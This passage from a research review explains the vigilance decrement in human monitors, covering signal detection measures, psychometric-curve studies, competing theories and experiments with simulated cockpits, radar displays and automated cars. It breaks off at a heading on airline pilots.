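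A harder task largely avoids the problem. If true d′ were 3 and c rose from 0.5 to 1.0, hits would fall by the same amount, from 84% to 69%. But false alarms would fall from about five in 200 to about one, and the analyst would have some chance of detecting the change in criterion. Swets and Kristofferson advised researchers in 1970 to use signals weak enough to give a d′ of 1 to 2, and to aim for false alarm rates above 2%.

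Switching to another index of sensitivity doesn't necessarily help. Many researchers have used A′, which analysts can calculate even when there are no false alarms. But A′ then equals 0.75 plus a quarter of the hit rate, so any fall in hits lowers it. In the example above, it would drop from 0.96 to 0.92. Klein and Feltmate report simulations by Jason McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity. Another correction, which adds half an observation to each count, performed much better in those simulations. It would not solve the problem for the monitor with a d′ of 5, because it would still replace her false-alarm rate of zero with one of about 0.25%.

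Jerison recalled that the psychologist Donald Norman had once suggested changing vigilance experiments so that people would commit more false alarms. Jerison objected that the scarcity of false alarms might be part of what made the situation a vigilance task. An experiment that prompts people to respond often may measure d′ well but be a poor model of watching a quiet control panel.

### The lure-word experiment

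Thomson, Besner and Smilek also ran an experiment designed to raise the false alarm rate. Participants saw words one at a time for 12 minutes and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, lures replaced some of the object words. The lures were 50 words for animals without four legs, and they appeared as often as the target words.

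When the researchers analysed all responses together, sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter in both groups. When they compared only target words with lures, where false alarms were common enough to measure, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. They concluded that the usual losses of sensitivity might really be shifts in criterion.

Fraulini and colleagues objected that signal detection theory normally assumes two kinds of event, but this experiment had three. Participants may have used one cut-off to separate objects from animals and another to separate animals with four legs from the rest. There are also three sensitivities, one for each pair of categories, and the analysis of lures tested only one. Participants also had to process the many neutral words that came between targets and lures.

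These objections limit the conclusion but do not invalidate the result. In this experiment, people did not become worse at telling target words from lures. Whether they became worse at telling targets from objects remains unknown, because false alarms to objects were too rare to measure this reliably.

Fraulini and colleagues also questioned whether an unsupervised online task could replace a laboratory watch, since participants could do it anywhere and with anyone present. The same five researchers later tested this by giving the word task to 130 people in a laboratory, and partly replicated the original results (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*).

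The type of judgement is a more serious limitation. People know that an eagle doesn't have four legs, so someone who responds to "eagle" has probably answered carelessly or too fast. Sensitivity seems more likely to fall when the evidence is hard to make out. In a 1983 experiment, Keith Nuechterlein and colleagues showed people a stream of blurred digits and asked them to respond to zeros. Measured sensitivity fell within five minutes.

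The reply disagreed with the original paper less than its tone suggests. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that people become stricter about reporting a signal during a watch and that this may contribute to the decrement. They maintained that sensitivity usually falls too, and that rejecting this was premature. Neither side could settle the question with hit and false alarm rates alone, because two numbers can't determine sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses.

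### Psychometric curves

A researcher can get more information by varying signal strength. Suppose participants see two dots and must report when the gap between them exceeds a certain size. The researcher shows gaps of many sizes and plots the share reported against gap size. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve, with few reports for small gaps and many for large ones.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain that each part of the curve reflects a different process. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve to the right, because people need a larger gap before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people then miss even very large gaps, and guesses during lapses raise its bottom. Comparing curves from early and late in a watch can therefore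 show which process has changed.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual watch by 99 young adults. They found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block. The evidence for lower sensitivity supported the traditional view that sensitivity can fall, but later studies weakened that evidence.

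An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles and colleagues, 2021), found very strong evidence that lapses increased during the watch and strong evidence that the criterion became stricter, but only slight evidence that sensitivity fell. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, reported that criterion shifts and lapses accounted for most of the decrement.

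Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues used psychometric curves to reanalyze existing data from 553 people. Participants judged the direction of an arrow, but had to press a different key if it was slightly higher or lower than usual. The original analysis had used A′ and found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that the reanalysis found evidence for lapses instead.

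Lapses of attention can look like lower sensitivity when a model doesn't account for them. If a participant misses a few obvious signals because her mind is elsewhere, the curve that plots her detection rate against signal strength levels off below 100%. A model whose curve must reach 100% can fit those misses only by making the curve less steep, which researchers can mistake for a loss of sensitivity. Leaving guesses out of the model can cause a similar error at the bottom of the curve.

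The strongest evidence against a general loss of sensitivity comes from the largest of the recent psychometric-curve experiments. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), 356 people watched pairs of small visual probes and reported when the distance between them exceeded a limit. The researchers added moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute because earlier work suggested that such demanding conditions would reduce sensitivity. Participants also seem to have had to judge the distance against a remembered limit, which would make this the kind of fast task in which Parasuraman had found a loss of sensitivity.

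The researchers found decisive evidence that people became stricter about reporting a signal, lapsed more and guessed "signal" less often. They also found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They reanalysed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss and traced the apparent loss to a badly specified model.

Models without a change in sensitivity explained the data better than models with one, which is more informative than a failure to find an effect. But much of the psychometric-curve work comes from one group of collaborators, and their online watches have been short. A null result from a short watch can't rule out a loss of sensitivity that develops over Parasuraman's 45 minutes or Mackworth's two hours.

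Outside that group, Skinner, Cook and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a continuous performance task in a 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. But d′ still falls in standard analyses. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reported a large fall over an 18-minute task in the group without feedback, equal to 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes. That analysis used only hits and false alarms, so it could not show whether lapses had caused part of the fall.

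In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe a recent move from standard signal detection measures towards psychometric curves. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that only criterion shifts and lapses have proved robust in the studies that followed McCarley and Yamani's. Klein and Feltmate, however, consider it unwarranted to rule out real declines in sensitivity in every vigilance task, though they accept that low false alarm rates and lapses can make sensitivity appear to decline when it has not. They recommend using methods that avoid these errors to repeat Parasuraman's comparison of different tasks.

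### Monitoring numbers instead of lights and sounds

Most of this evidence comes from sensory tasks, whereas many people who monitor automated systems read numbers or text. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested a numerical task in the study where they explained the psychometric method. They told 200 online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers watching for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings of network activity and had to judge whether the set as a whole was too high. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510. The two overlapped enough that no single reading could show whether a set was malicious. One set in five was malicious.

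Over 12 minutes the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, and the data were compatible with no change. False alarms hardly changed either. The model nevertheless estimated that lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, while participants became slightly better at estimating the average of the readings. The data also favoured no change in their criterion.

The rise in lapses had little practical effect because participants often responded "malicious" even when they were not attending. According to the model, they did so in about 70% of lapses early in the watch and 56% later. Combined with the lapse rates, these figures imply that participants would have failed to report even the most obvious possible attack about 1.5% of the time at first and 3% later.

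The task lasted twelve minutes and had a signal every few seconds, which is an easy test of endurance, so the results may not apply to a whole shift in which only one attack occurs. The researchers also removed 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any of three four-minute blocks. This excluded participants who had misunderstood the task, but it may also have excluded some who did well at first and then stopped paying attention.

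### Why the cause matters for remedies

A remedy that doesn't match the cause of a decline can produce many extra false alarms. Suppose the reviewer of AI-drafted replies is catching only 65% of faulty replies, and her manager tells her to flag more freely until she catches 80% again. If her criterion had become stricter, this would restore her original performance, and she would wrongly flag 45 of the 900 sound replies. If she had lost sensitivity, she would have to flag about 210 sound replies to reach 80%. If she were lapsing on just under a fifth of the replies, she would have to flag about 270, because she would need to catch nearly every faulty reply she read to make up for the ones she hadn't read.

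The remedy for lower sensitivity is to change the evidence, for example by strengthening the signals, slowing the pace, or placing a reference copy beside the item. If the monitor's criterion has become stricter, the remedy is to change what she expects or what she gains from reporting, for example by telling her how often failures really occur or reducing the penalty for false alarms. Neither remedy helps much if she is not looking. She then needs help returning to the task, or a system that still works while her attention is elsewhere, such as one with a warning that stays on until she responds or a second person who checks the same items.

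An employer could find out why a monitor is missing errors by planting known errors that range from subtle to glaring. If she misses mainly subtle ones late in the shift, the employer can check her false alarms to see whether she has lost sensitivity or become stricter about what she flags. If she starts to miss glaring ones as well, her attention is probably lapsing, and telling her to flag more freely would mostly produce more false alarms.

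## Theories of why detection declines

Monitors may lapse more often late in a watch or become stricter about what they report. Researchers have attributed these changes to exhaustion, boredom, weakening control over attention, the appeal of other activities, and mistaken expectations about how often signals occur.

### Resource depletion

Resource theory treats attention as a limited supply that monitoring uses up. A person monitoring a system uses some of it on each event, and the next event arrives before the supply has recovered. As the supply shrinks, she eventually processes some events too poorly to recognize a signal. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that this supply consists of specific executive processing resources, and they object to critics who conflate the theory with the social psychology claim that people run out of willpower.

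*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argued for the claim in its title using performance data, people's ratings of workload and stress, and measurements of blood flow in the brain. Psychologists had traditionally regarded vigilance tasks as easy and blamed the decrement on falling arousal.

The blood-flow measurements work because active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens nearby blood vessels and lets more blood through. An ultrasound sensor in a headband can track the speed of blood in the artery that supplies most of each half of the brain. If that speed indicates how much of the resource a person is using, it should fall along with detection and be higher on more demanding tasks.

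*Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) reviews five such studies. In the first, by Mayleben and colleagues, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. One group looked for pairs in which one line was longer than the other. A second group looked for pairs in which both lines were longer than usual, which they could only judge from memory. Detection and blood flow fell together in both groups, and blood flow was higher in the memory group. Blood flow stayed steady in people who looked at the same lines without having to detect anything, so watching a repetitive display was not enough to lower it.

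Hitchcock and colleagues then tried to slow the depletion. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for planes on a collision course. Some heard a recorded voice say "LOOK" as a warning that a collision course would appear within the next five updates of the display. A person who could rely on the voice could rest between warnings. Detection held steady when the warnings were always right, fell when they were right 80% or 40% of the time, and fell furthest when there were none. When the planes were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain at the end of the watch was also highest with warnings that were always right and lowest with none. The warnings made no difference to blood flow on the left side, or on either side when the planes were easy to see.

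These results fit resource theory, but there are other explanations. A monitor who gets a reliable warning saves effort, but she also knows that one of the next five updates contains a signal, so she has good reason to report anything doubtful. Blood flow would also fall if people gradually stopped trying. The comparison with passive viewers doesn't rule this out, because those viewers had no task to put less effort into.

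A shorter experiment challenges the depletion explanation more directly. Helton and colleagues gave people a fast 12-minute task, and detection fell while blood flow and blood oxygen in the brain remained stable. Warm and colleagues suggest that these measures may need more time to show a decline. If so, the measures cannot show that depletion caused the early losses, which are often the steepest part of the decrement.

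It is also unclear what the resource is. Glucose is one candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues note reports that low blood sugar did not impair performance on sustained attention tasks. They describe a proposal that brain cells can draw on stored glycogen when a task seems worth the effort, which might explain those results. Nobody has shown that either fuel causes the vigilance decrement.

### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

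Underload theories attribute the decline to the monotony of the task. Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed in 1997 that the mental system that supervises attention becomes less effective when events repeat and signals are infrequent. The person monitoring begins to respond out of routine instead of examining each event, and treats a signal like any other event.

They designed a task to encourage this routine. People saw a stream of digits and pressed a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People with traumatic brain injuries made more errors than people without them, and healthy people made more errors if they reported more absent-mindedness in daily life. These results suggest that the task measures something related to everyday absent-mindedness, but they don't show that mindlessness increases during a watch.

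In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues tested whether mindlessness causes the decrement. They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Pictures of parts appeared 20 times a minute, and one part in 20 was faulty. Half of the students pressed a key for each faulty part, as in a normal vigilance task. The others pressed for each good part and held back for faulty ones, which should have made their responses more routine. If mindlessness causes the decrement, the second group should have shown a steeper decline and found the work less demanding.

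Neither happened. Detection fell in both groups, but less among the students who pressed for good parts. Those students wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group, which Grier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of switching between pressing and holding back. The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, near the upper end of the scale and well above those of other students who had sorted cards for four minutes. They also reported more distress and less engagement than the general population on which the stress questionnaire was standardized.

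The experiment is good evidence against the idea that monitors drift into an effortless routine, but only 16 students in each group rated their workload, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Each student gave only one rating, at the end, so the ratings cannot show what students were doing when they missed a particular part. After the watch, students also reported more thoughts about the task and their performance than they had before it. A student who is worrying about her performance is not mindless, but she may still not be looking at the parts.

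According to mind-wandering theories, detection declines because the monitor's attention moves from the display to her own thoughts. Researchers test this by interrupting people at intervals to ask what they were thinking about. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports that errors and off-task thoughts typically increase together during a task. But this pattern doesn't show whether mind-wandering causes the errors. The monitor's mind may instead wander because she is tired and has stopped trying.

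Varying task difficulty is a better way to test whether mind-wandering or depletion causes the decrement. People's minds generally wander less on more demanding tasks, according to *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2015). A harder task should therefore slow the decline in detection if mind-wandering causes it, and make it steeper if depletion does.

Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for both predictions. In one study, detection declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, although later studies did not always replicate this result. The evidence may conflict partly because researchers mean different things by difficulty. The decrement is usually larger when signals are harder to see, but people have performed better when signals were more varied. Faint signals make each inspection harder without making the task more interesting,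 while varied signals may help hold attention.

### Why a boring task can feel demanding

Vigilance tasks can give people too little to do and still receive high workload ratings, because a task that is simple at each step can be hard to keep doing. Deciding whether two dots are the same distance from a third takes little thought, but making that decision a thousand times, when nearly every answer is the same, requires a person to keep bringing her attention back to something that does not hold it. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018) attributes the difficulty of these tasks to maintaining attention on something monotonous rather than to their complexity.

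The NASA Task Load Index, the rating scale that Grier and colleagues used, also combines several kinds of experience. It covers mental demand and effort, but also frustration, which boredom can increase. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), ratings of effort tended to fall during a demanding memory task while ratings of discomfort rose. A single overall score at the end of a watch could hide a similar change.

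High ratings therefore count against only the version of the underload account in which the monitor relaxes and stops trying. They are compatible with a version in which a dull display makes her work hard to stay on task and she increasingly fails. They also don't establish that a mental resource is depleted, since a task can feel effortful without using one up.

### Resource control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined the two approaches in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), arguing that neither boredom nor depletion alone explained the full range of findings. They proposed that the total amount of attention stays constant during a watch and that the mind naturally tends to wander. Executive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts toward a goal, keeps attention on the display. This control weakens with time, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts and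 less to the task.

Mind-wandering harms performance only when it takes attention that the task needs, according to one of the theory's six principles listed in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Suppose an easy task requires 60% of a monitor's attention and a hard one requires 90%. If wandering thoughts take up 30%, she will do well on the easy task but not on the hard one. If they take up 50%, she will do badly on both. The theory can therefore explain why minds wander more during easy tasks while performance sometimes suffers more on hard ones.

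Unlike simple depletion, it also predicts that a monitor who keeps her executive control should keep detecting signals. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 617 people who had done the same kind of arrow task as in Román-Caballero's reanalysis, where the critical signal is an arrow out of line. The researchers measured executive control by how much worse people judged the central arrow's direction when the arrows around it pointed the opposite way.

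Executive control weakened during the task, and detection fell more steeply in people whose control weakened than in those whose control did not. Luna and colleagues found the same pattern in separate data from 340 people. But the correlation between the two declines was only 0.14 in size, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. More importantly, detection also fell in people whose control had not weakened.

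The measure of change in executive control was unreliable, so the true relationship may be stronger. The study was also correlational. Satterfield and colleagues tried to manipulate executive control by having some participants tire it before a watch, but those participants' performance over time did not differ from that of the others.

The theory also doesn't clearly explain why control declines. If control itself runs out, the theory becomes another version of the depletion theory. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* links the decline to falling motivation or effort. Hemmerich and colleagues say people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to the rarity of signals, but they consider this explanation rather abstract.

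### Opportunity cost

According to *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013), people monitoring a display stop concentrating because continuing no longer seems worthwhile. Attention they give to the display isn't available for anything else, so their minds compare the value of continuing with the value of the best alternative, usually without their being aware of it. They experience the cost of missing that alternative as effort, and when the cost becomes too high relative to the reward, they give the task less attention.

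A monitor who can't leave her desk can still daydream. As *Feeling the force* explains, daydreaming brings an immediate reward, and a demanding task leaves less room for it, so she gives up more by doing such a task. If the task's reward is fixed, the balance between what she gives up and what she gains gets worse as the work continues. Boring work may also feel hard because almost anything else would be more rewarding.

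Seli et al. (2018) found that people adjust how much their minds wander when they expect a task's demands to change. This suggests that some inattention is strategic, because people whose control had failed could not time their lapses to suit the task. The finding doesn't show that the same strategy causes detection to decline over an hour's watch.

An experimenter can distinguish opportunity cost from depletion by offering people a larger reward late in a watch without giving them a rest. If they stopped trying because the task wasn't worth the effort, detection should recover and stay high while the reward makes it worthwhile. If they were depleted, they might improve briefly at most. Luna and colleagues cite an experiment by Reteig and colleagues in which an unexpected payment after an hour partly restored performance. In another, by Esterman and colleagues, the prospect of losing a large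 sum for an error reduced the decrement. But Hemmerich and colleagues say rewards have improved performance only briefly.

A partial and temporary recovery does little to decide between the theories, because it could mean either that people had a small reserve left or that the payment soon stopped seeming worth the effort. The opportunity cost model is hard to refute unless researchers measure the value of the alternatives separately. Otherwise, they can explain any failure to recover by saying the reward was too small.

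### Expectancy and probability matching

Expectancy theory attributes the decline to a monitor's changing estimate of how often signals occur, and doesn't require fatigue or boredom. She continually updates this estimate from what she has seen so far and uses it to decide how readily to report a signal. If her estimate starts too high, she reports more signals than there are. As she learns that they are rarer, she reports fewer, until her reports roughly equal the number of signals, which psychologists call probability matching. Many laboratory participants have good reason to overestimate at first, because they have just practised with unusually frequent signals.

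Detection could fall substantially for this reason alone. Suppose the reviewer of AI-drafted replies reads 1,000 replies, of which 50 are faulty. With her original hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%, she flags 40 faulty replies and about 48 sound ones, or about 88 in total. If she reduces her flags to match the 50 faults while her sensitivity stays the same, she will flag about 33 faulty replies and 17 sound ones. Her hit rate will have fallen to about 65%, although she reads as carefully as before.

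Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. Participants at first overestimated how often signals would occur, and correcting this was a major reason they became stricter about reporting them. One of the blood-flow studies that Warm and colleagues review also fits the explanation. People watched or listened for unusually short flashes or sounds, and both hits and false alarms fell during the 40-minute watch, as they would with matching, although lapses would also lower both.

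A more direct test would be to change the signal rate people expect when they start the watch. Probability matching should cause little or no decline in participants who practise with the true signal rate, while depletion should affect them as much as anyone else. Participants who practise with signals rarer than in the real watch should report more of them as the watch goes on.

But matching cannot be the only cause. Mackworth and Taylor's participants did worse over time even when they knew how the signals were distributed, and even in the forced-choice version of the task. Matching also doesn't explain why people sometimes miss unmistakable signals. Someone monitoring a real system may also have trouble learning the true failure rate. If nobody tells her which failures she missed, each miss makes failures seem rarer than they are, and she may require more evidence before reporting a failure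 than the true rate justifies.

### How to tell which mechanism dominates

Klein and Feltmate think no single theory will explain the vigilance decrement. They see some truth in each theory and expect several mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the situation. They also criticize how theories are usually tested, with supporters of one explanation deriving a prediction from it and using the result to argue against its rivals.

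The evidence on how performance changes supports their view. Expectancy can explain why people become stricter about reporting signals, but not why they lapse. Mind-wandering can explain the lapses, though it explains less well why people who are looking at the display report fewer doubtful signals. The mixture also seems to vary between tasks. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* (2021) found differences in mind-wandering between a test of quick reactions and the digit task that Robertson's group designed.

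But an employer can't tell from a list of contributing mechanisms which one matters most in a particular job. To find out, researchers would need to change one suspected cause at a time, randomly assign people to the conditions, and measure how much the decline shrinks.

| Change to the watch | If depletion dominates | If another mechanism dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward late in the watch, without a rest | Brief or partial recovery at most | Opportunity cost: detection recovers and stays high |
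| Make events more varied, with signals equally easy to see | Detection falls at least as fast | Underload: detection falls more slowly |
| Practise with the true signal rate | Detection falls as before | Expectancy: detection falls little or not at all |
| Help people keep their executive control | Detection still falls | Resource control: detection holds steady |

Suppose detection normally falls by 15 percentage points on a task, but by only 4 after people practise with the true signal rate. Mistaken expectations would then account for about 11 of the 15 points. If raising the reward late in the watch restored only 2 points in another group, the two results together would strongly suggest that expectancy is the main cause. The shares need not add up to 15, because one change can affect two mechanisms. A higher reward, for example, may lead monitors to concentrate harder and to report doubtful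 signals more readily. To separate these effects, researchers would need to record false alarms and include some very obvious signals.

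## Experiments in which people monitor simulated automation

Unlike participants in a clock test, people who supervise automation usually have other work to do, and the system deals with most problems without them. Researchers have built simulated cockpits, radar rooms and cars to find out whether detection still falls with time under those conditions, and how much of any loss comes from trust in the system.

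### A flight simulation with imperfect automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how the reliability of automation affects the people monitoring it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and watched four gauges for out-of-range readings.

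Participants did the first two tasks by hand while automation monitored the gauges. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in each 10-minute block. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. The critical signals were the malfunctions that the automation missed. During these, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key.

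| Condition | Malfunctions the automation caught per block | Failures left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth session to simulate a total breakdown.

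In the first block, the groups with constant and variable automation did not differ significantly. From the second block on, the variable group caught significantly more failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The constant group improved once the automation failed completely, but still did not catch up with the variable group.

A vigilance decrement cannot explain this difference, because both groups watched the same gauges for the same length of time. The rarity of failures is also an unlikely cause. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those with seven failures to find in each block did no better than those with two. But that comparison is weak, because an even split of the 24 participants would have put only six people in each of those subgroups.

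In a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 people, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. Long sessions with fairly reliable automation therefore harmed detection only when people also had other tasks to do.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. They drew on Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes would prevent them from settling on a view. Complacency takes time to develop, so a researcher who tests only one group could mistake it for a vigilance decrement. But the variable group improved while the gap between the groups widened, and people who were simply tiring would not improve.

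The low detection rate in the constant group may have other causes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, so some participants may have neglected the gauges because they were following instructions. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, also point out that earlier studies always put the automated task at the edge of the display, away from the manual work. Both factors could have lowered detection, but they applied equally to the variable group, so they don't explain why the constant group did worse.

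The 1992 report measured detection and reaction time but not where people looked, so it is less clear how the constant group used its attention. That group missed more failures and performed only as well as the others on the joystick and fuel tasks. Its members may have looked at the gauges less often, or looked as often but taken in less.

More reliable automation did not guarantee that the person and machine together would catch more malfunctions. Automation with variable reliability caught an average of 11.5 of 16 malfunctions. A person who caught 80% of the remaining 4.5 would bring the total to about 15.1. To match that, someone working with automation at a constant 87.5% reliability would have to catch more than half of the malfunctions it missed. Making automation deliberately less reliable is not practical, but Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation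 on monitoring of automated systems*, improved monitoring by varying whether the person or the automation did the task.

### A single failure in half an hour

Even the better automation in these experiments failed every five minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* by including only one failure. They compared how many people detected it when it occurred in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session with how many detected it when it occurred in the last 10.

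| What people did | Early failures compared with late ones |
|---|---|
| Watched a simple visual display | More people detected early ones |
| Monitored simulated engine gauges only | No difference |
| Monitored the gauges while tracking a target and managing fuel | More people detected early ones |

People doing all three tasks were also worse at detecting the automation failure than they were at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine without automation.

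The decline on the simple display is an ordinary vigilance decrement, since there was no automation to trust. The decline among people doing three tasks has at least two possible causes, because a failure in the last 10 minutes follows both more time on task and a longer run of faultless automation. Moving a single failure later in the session always increases both.

The group that only monitored the gauges spent just as long on the task and saw the automation work just as well, yet detected late failures as often as early ones. Neither time on the task nor reliable automation was therefore enough to cause a decline. One explanation is that four moving gauges kept people occupied without making them neglect anything. This would fit the finding, which Hemmerich and colleagues cite, that detection held steady under an intermediate mental load.

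### Air traffic displays

In the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected that air traffic controllers would come to supervise computers, and its researchers tested whether people could stay attentive while doing so. Earlier evidence was mixed. Adams had found that people's responses slowed by only about a second over three hours, and E. Elliott reported in 1960 that close simulations of radar and sonar searches never produced the usual early decline.

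Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, had 48 male students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Each aircraft had a label showing its identity, altitude and speed. Twenty times an hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, which participants understood as a malfunction that the computer had not detected. The number stayed on the screen for up to a minute. One group watched 4 aircraft, another 8 and a third 16.

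Participants missed one of the 1,920 signals. They took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond when monitoring 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed significantly during the session. Their quickest responses hardly changed, but the average of each person's slowest response rose from 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about three nautical miles in 23 seconds.

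This pattern suggests lapses, because a general loss of ability would have slowed the quick responses too. Some participants briefly closed their eyes before responding, more often later in the session, but the closures averaged only 2.4 seconds, too short to explain delays of 20 seconds. Yet at the end, participants described themselves as reasonably attentive and only slightly bored.

Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey (1978), in *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women*, repeated the 16-aircraft condition with 26 men and 26 women. Men and women slowed by similar amounts and together missed only three signals. This time the quickest responses also slowed, so lapses were probably not the only cause of the slowing. Thackray and colleagues attributed the change in the quickest responses to falling alertness and thought the first study had been too small to reveal it.

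The effect of a crowded screen varied between laboratories. In an experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein that the 1977 report reviews, people watched 32 symbols for 100 minutes, and their average response time rose from 8 seconds to 22. The increase disappeared when signals came about twice as often. Adams had found that a crowded screen did not make the slowing worse, and Thackray and colleagues could not explain the difference.

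Experiments with these displays tested attention to a monitoring task but did not measure the effect of trusting an aid. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone compared detection on an air traffic task with and without computer assistance. Parasuraman and colleagues nevertheless believed their own flight simulation provided the first evidence that complacency harms performance.

### Simulated automated driving

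Car drivers get much less time to respond than the FAA's participants did. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people spend 40 minutes in a simulated automated car watching for roadside hazards that the automation might not handle. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also reported high workload and stress. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning.

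The same researchers then varied how demanding the monitoring was. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them around 20 years old, rode for 40 minutes at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road. Most of the cars waiting at the junctions had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the participant's lane. Participants had to press a button when they saw a car sticking out. Each car stayed in view for about a third of a second.

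For half the participants, a waiting car appeared every two seconds, so they had 16 hazards to detect in each 10-minute period. For the others, a car appeared every four seconds, so they had 8. Some participants knew which side of the road the next car would be on, while others had to watch both sides.

Detection fell between the first and second 10-minute periods, then did not change reliably after that. It was lower overall when cars came quickly or from an unpredictable side. By the last period it had fallen by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, although statistical tests did not confirm that the decline was steeper when the task was harder. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia said the study suggested that the known difficulty of monitoring over time also applies to automated cars.

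The researchers concluded that monitoring had overloaded the drivers, partly because measured sensitivity fell. But they measured it with A′, which can fall even if sensitivity stays the same, because people become stricter about reporting signals. Participants had reason to become stricter, since 10% of the cars in the practice drive were dangerous, nearly twice the share in the main drive. False alarms also fell, as expected if participants were adjusting to rarer hazards. In the 2018 study, false alarms stayed level while detection fell, so a stricter criterion is a less convincing explanation there.

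Drivers in the second study rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration well above the middle of the workload scale, but in most other studies people have rated automated driving as less work than driving by hand. The difference may come from the simulated road. In the faster condition it had a junction every 176 feet, and drivers had to judge 30 parked cars a minute, which few real drivers have to do.

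People may also notice fewer hazards late in any long drive, so a decline during automated driving doesn't show that automation caused it. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, note that performance on detection tasks declines over time in manual driving too. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found a larger decline with automation than without it.

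The overload explanation does not easily account for that result. Manual drivers have to steer and control speed as well as watch for hazards, so if demand alone caused the decline, their vigilance should fall faster than that of drivers using automation. Steering may instead help keep their attention on the road. *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study that recorded brain activity during automated and manual driving, likewise attributes drivers' loss of vigilance under partial automation to reduced engagement with the task. Both explanations could still be partly right, since drivers may lose interest on a quiet road and struggle on a very busy one.

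### Airline pilots in a full simulator

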